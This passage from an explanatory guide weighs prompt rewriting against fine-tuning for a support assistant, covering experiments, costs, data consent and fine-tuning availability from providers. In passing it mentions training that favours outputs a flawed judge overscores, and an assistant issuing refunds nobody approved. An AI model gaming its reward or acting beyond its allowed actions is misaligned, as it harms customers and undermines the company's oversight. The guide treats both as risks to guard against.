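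On HotpotQA and HoVer, GEPA's rewriting model received a list of the documents that the system had failed to find, while GRPO received only a score. The experiment therefore partly compares detailed feedback with scores. This matters when choosing what to collect from users, because a comment such as "That menu is gone" is closer to the list of missing documents, and a thumbs-down is closer to the score. A company with good comments should expect more from prompt rewriting than one with only votes.

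GRPO might have done better with other settings, although the researchers tried several by hand. They also tried training all the weights instead of an adapter, but only on a simplified version of HoVer, and found a similar gap.

### Why human ratings could change the result

In these experiments, software scored every run immediately. If a support specialist spent six minutes scoring each run, GRPO's 24,000 runs would take 2,400 hours and GEPA's average of 3,936 would take about 390. Both would take more staff time than the company could spare, so it would use an LLM judge or a reward model instead. Both methods would then favor outputs that the judge or reward model mistakenly scored too high, and training would probably do so to a greater degree.

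GEPA also saves less human effort than a count of runs suggests. DPO and KTO can train on answers people have already rated, so they need no new ratings until the company tests the result. GEPA searches for better prompts and keeps producing new answers as it does so, and something has to score each one.

Finally, GEPA's starting prompts were very simple. The invoicing company has already edited its prompt many times, so a search would probably improve it less.

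### The October 2026 comparison with DPO

*Explore More, Validate Less* compared DPO with several prompt searches on two small models and five sets of questions. The averages were:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt and weights | 19.4 | 41.4 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 40.0 |
| GEPA | 21.3 | 43.0 |
| The paper's better new search | 22.8 | 45.7 |

Each of the paper's two new searches beat DPO in nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset. GEPA beat DPO in five, lost in four and tied in one. The results support choosing the new searches over DPO much more strongly than they support choosing prompt rewriting in general.

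DPO also had very little data. The model wrote four answers to each of at most 150 training questions, and a question is useful only if some of its answers are better than others. Llama answered about 9% of questions correctly on the hardest dataset. If its four attempts at each question were independent, at most a third of the questions would have produced both a right and a wrong answer. The prompt searches could use up to 300 more questions to choose their best prompt, whereas the DPO score always came from the checkpoint after two passes. The paper doesn't equalise the methods' costs either.

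### Combining the two, and where training wins

A company can both rewrite its prompt and train its model. Agrawal and colleagues cite two papers on this by Soylu, Ziems and others. The 2024 paper's title calls fine-tuning and prompt optimization "two great steps that work better together". It makes sense to improve the prompt first, because the model then produces better answers to learn from. The company should then train with that prompt in place and test which instructions it can remove.

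Besides AIME, DPO had the best score of any method for Llama on IFBench, though only by a third of a point. The stronger evidence for training comes from live products such as Cursor's Tab and Composer, which improved after training on users' reactions. But Cursor compared each trained model with its predecessor, so the results don't show what the same effort on the prompt would have achieved.

### What to try first for each kind of failure

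These averages are less useful to the invoicing company than knowing what causes its own failures, which it can find out by rerunning a conversation with one part replaced.

| Failure | First remedy | Sign that the remedy has failed | When to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Correct the article or the search | The answer is still wrong when the right article is in the prompt | If the model often misreads articles; never to store the fact |
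| House style | A short instruction and two or three examples | Specialists keep making the same changes to answers | When the style is settled and hundreds of corrected answers exist |
| Changing policy | A dated article, with a code check for strict rules | Answers follow the old policy although the article is current | Only to make the model follow the supplied policy |
| Weak skill | A tool, a worked example or a stronger model | Every attempt fails even with the right information | When people or software can grade the skill reliably |
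| Cost or speed | A shorter prompt or a smaller model | The smaller model fails the rubric too often | When the company has enough approved answers to teach the smaller model |
| Unsafe default | Limits in code, a filter and an instruction | Test attacks or real requests get past them | When the fault recurs in many forms; keep the limits in place |

House style is the hardest case to decide. A rule that is easy to state, such as "Use the customer's own menu names", belongs in the prompt. The prompt can also ask for short, friendly answers, but specialists may recognise the right tone without being able to describe it. Training the model on a few hundred of their corrections may then work better than adding another paragraph to the prompt.

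For unsafe behaviour, speed matters most. If the assistant has started issuing refunds that nobody approved, an engineer can change the refund tool within an hour so that it requires approval. Training might later make the assistant attempt unapproved refunds less often, but it couldn't guarantee that the attempts stop.

### How the two kinds of change differ afterwards

| | Steering | Training |
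|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to edit, then hours or days to test | Usually weeks for a first run; about five hours per cycle at Cursor |
| Cost | Low at first, then some extra on every request | High at first; later requests may cost more or less |
| Reversibility | Staff can remove one instruction | Staff can restore the old weights, but they lose everything else the run taught |
| Reach | Requests whose prompt contains the change | Potentially every answer from that copy of the model |
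| Readability | Anyone can read the new text | Staff can learn what changed only by testing |
| When the base model changes | The text carries over but needs retesting | The company has to train again |

Training data, like prompts, can remain useful after a model is replaced. If the invoicing company keeps its corrected answers, a second training run costs much less than the first, because the specialists have already done most of the work.

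Training can change a model's answers on many subjects. This is useful when a behavior should apply everywhere, but it makes side effects such as weaker refusals harder to find. A bad instruction about exports will mostly harm answers about exports, but after training on export answers, the company has to check other subjects too.

### Who can train the leading models

In late 2026, ordinary customers can't train the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Anthropic's *Glossary* states that the Claude API doesn't currently offer fine-tuning, although interested customers can ask their Anthropic contact about it. AWS customers could once train one old Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, in a single region. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* states that AWS stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs on a model when it labels the model Legacy. Claude 3 Haiku got that label in that region on March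 10, 2026, and reached its end of life there on September 10.

AWS gave Llama 3.1 and 3.3 the same label on September 30. Amazon's own Nova models are the only text models left from the fine-tuning list that AWS published earlier in the year. Customers can also use reinforcement fine-tuning on open-weight models. AWS advertises this method as working with a small set of prompts.

Existing OpenAI customers can start fine-tuning jobs until January 6, 2027. Eight days later, on January 14, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, along with customers' fine-tuned copies. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide lists only o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, as supported.

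Besides its restricted GPT-5 service, Microsoft sells current customers training on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, as it announced in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026).

Google offers the newest models for fine-tuning of the group. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, fine-tuning has been generally available for Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Flash Lite models since October 19, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash since November 20. Google released four general-purpose Gemini 4 models in October and November without announcing fine-tuning for any of them.

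The new Gemini 3 services use supervised fine-tuning, so they need corrected answers. A company with preference pairs would need Google Cloud's preference tuning, which Google announced for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash models. A company that wants to train on single votes with KTO will probably need an open-weight model.

### Permission to train on conversations

The invoicing company's customers are businesses, and their conversations contain the names and debts of people who may never have heard of the company. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a firm that handles personal data on a customer's behalf may do so only on that customer's instructions. Those instructions clearly cover answering a support question, but they probably don't cover training a model for the company's own benefit unless the contract provides for it.

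The company should ask customers for permission to train on their conversations separately from permission to investigate a complaint, and treat silence as a refusal. Before training, it should remove names, amounts and account numbers. It should also record which conversations it used to train each checkpoint. If a customer later withdraws permission, the company can leave that customer's records out of the next run and, if necessary, delete the adapter and train again.

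Steering needs care too, because a comment copied into the shared prompt could reveal one customer's details to another. The logged answers came from a rented model, so the company should check whether its contract with the provider restricts using them to train another model.

### When a firm becomes a model provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission's threshold for these duties is one-third of the computation used to train the original model, and the invoicing company's training would stay far below it.

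For a given model, training computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. Suppose the company has 1,600 corrected answers, each 2,000 tokens long including its prompt, and trains the model on them three times, for a total of 9.6 million tokens. If the original training used 10 trillion tokens, the company adds about one-millionth of the original computation. It would need more than three trillion tokens to cross the threshold.

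The Act also places duties on firms that supply AI systems, such as making sure people know they are talking to a machine. The company has those duties whether it adjusts the application or trains the model.

### Running both loops from one store

Prompt editors and training engineers can use the same store of feedback as long as they don't score a version with ratings that helped to make it. This applies to prompt writing as much as to training, because an editor who reads forty failures and writes instructions to fix them will produce a prompt that does well on those forty.

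The company can assign 80% of its customer firms at random to a development group and 20% to a test group, and keep them there. Editors and engineers may use anything from the development group, subject to permission. They don't see the test group's conversations before a release.

Splitting by conversation would be easier but would put near-copies in both groups, because colleagues at one firm often ask the same thing. If 30% of test questions have a near-copy in the training data, and the model gets all of these right from memory and 90% of the others right, it will score 93% on the test.

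At 50,000 conversations a month, the test group provides about 10,000 of them, so the company has plenty of test requests and grading is the main expense. The company can draw new test requests for every release, which keeps it from gradually favoring versions that scored well on the same requests by luck.

The monthly random sample of 400 conversations should still cover all customers. Once the company has reported the month's score, it can give the editors the sampled conversations from the development group, because they need to see the failures. The next sample will contain only later conversations, so nobody could have used them to write the current prompt.

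Each record needs a list of its past uses, such as "read for the March prompt" or "trained checkpoint 4". The list should include any use in writing an LLM judge's rubric. If a judge supplied the training reward, its score alone can't show that the training worked, so people have to grade some of the new answers.

Each training example should also link to the articles its answer is based on. When the export menu moves, all approved answers that name the old menu become bad examples, and the company needs to find and remove them all.

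The two loops can run at different speeds. Editors might release changes every week, while engineers train once or twice a year on whatever faults remain. The prompt should stay fixed during a training test, or the company won't know which change helped.

The company should keep the store on its own systems. OpenAI scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts and its evaluation dashboard to shut down on November 30, 2026, leaving customers to move their prompts and evaluations elsewhere.

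### A costed choice for the support assistant

Every figure in this example is an assumption unless it comes from a named source. Staff time costs $60 an hour. The month's 5,000 unacceptable conversations have the same mix of causes as the 100 failures the company replayed: 2,100 come from missing documents, 1,350 from unclear instructions, 650 from tool errors, 500 from limits of the model and 400 from unknown causes.

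**Repairing the application.** The company spends 120 hours on articles, prompts and tools, then 20 hours a month on upkeep, at a cost of $21,600 in the first year. Longer prompts add $600 a month. The work prevents 60% of the failures caused by documents, instructions and tools. An automated prompt search would cost little more, since Agrawal and colleagues paid $86 in total to run GEPA on six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini.

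**Using a stronger model for hard questions.** The company sends 5,000 conversations a month to a stronger model, at an extra 20 cents each. These include 400 of the 500 conversations that the current model can't handle.

**Training.** The company moves its ordinary questions to a model it can fine-tune, which performs as well as the current one before training. Specialists write 1,600 corrections at ten minutes each, for $16,000. Engineering and safety tests take 150 hours and cost $9,000. A second run later in the year costs $6,000. Higher charges for the tuned model add $500 a month; Google Cloud notes that rates for tuned models can include a premium. By this stage, 540 failures from instructions and 100 from the model's limits remain each month, and training prevents half of them.

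| Step, in order | First-year cost | Failures prevented per month | Cost per failure prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the application | $28,800 | 2,460 | $0.98 |
| Use a stronger model for hard questions | $12,000 | 400 | $2.50 |
| Train | $37,000 | 320 | $9.64 |

The company should repair the application and use the stronger model for hard questions. Together, these steps cut the failure rate from 10% to about 4.3%. Training would lower it to 3.6%. If each failure takes ten minutes of staff time, preventing one saves $10, so training would barely pay for itself.

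A small side effect would reverse even that result. If training spoiled 0.5% of the conversations that now go well, it would cause about 240 new failures a month. The net reduction would fall to 80 failures a month, at a cost of almost $40 each. Prompt edits can break answers too, but the company can withdraw one edit and keep the rest.

Training would look much better with ten times as many conversations. The corrections, engineering and second run would still cost $31,000, and even if the monthly charges also rose tenfold, each prevented failure would cost about $2.40. The company would also reconsider training if its specialists were already correcting answers as part of their work, because this would remove most of the $16,000 cost of corrections.

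### The dispute over continual training

Firms that rent their model have the strongest reason to try adjusting the application first. Most of the invoicing company's failures come from faults that a person can identify and fix the same day. Adjusting the application also lets the firm use the strongest available model and switch when a better one arrives. A tuned model has to outperform that newer model as well as its own earlier version.

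In an article by the software company Tessl, Laurie Voss of Arize argues that AI development has split between a few companies, such as Cursor, that train continuously on their own products and everyone else, who improves the prompts, tools and tests around the model. Voss sees OpenAI's withdrawal as a sign that "fine-tuning isn't what the average AI engineer wants to do". Arize sells monitoring for AI applications, so it benefits from this trend, but the providers' reduction in fine-tuning options is consistent with Voss's description.

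Jackson and colleagues at Cursor make the best case for continual training. They argue that developers can simulate a programmer's computer fairly well but not the programmer. Real use shows how programmers respond, and it provides more data as the product grows. Training on that data can also teach the model many small preferences that nobody would think to write down. They are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose programmers work differently from the average.

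On this view, occasional training is a poor compromise. Jackson and colleagues found that live feedback was noisy even when it came from the current checkpoint, and they needed large batches to see progress. Older feedback would make learning harder and increase the risk of over-optimisation, so a firm that trains twice a year can't expect Cursor's results from the same method.

Some of the disagreement is about facts that a firm can check. It can rerun failed cases with the right documents, instructions and tools and see how many still fail. If few do, training has little to fix. It can measure how much feedback it gets. Cursor collects billions of tokens per cycle, while the support assistant gets 700 votes a month. It can also compare that feedback with expert grades, since training on a signal that experts often contradict will make the product worse more quickly.

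The hardest thing to predict is how long a trained advantage will last. Suppose the provider in the costed example releases a new model after six months that avoids the same faults without training. The company would skip the second run and save six months of tuned-model charges, but it would still have spent $28,000 to prevent 1,920 failures, or almost $15 each. Cursor can handle this risk better because it controls its own model and can repeat its training on a new base. A company that rents its model can estimate the risk by testing each new model on past failures and counting how many are fixed.
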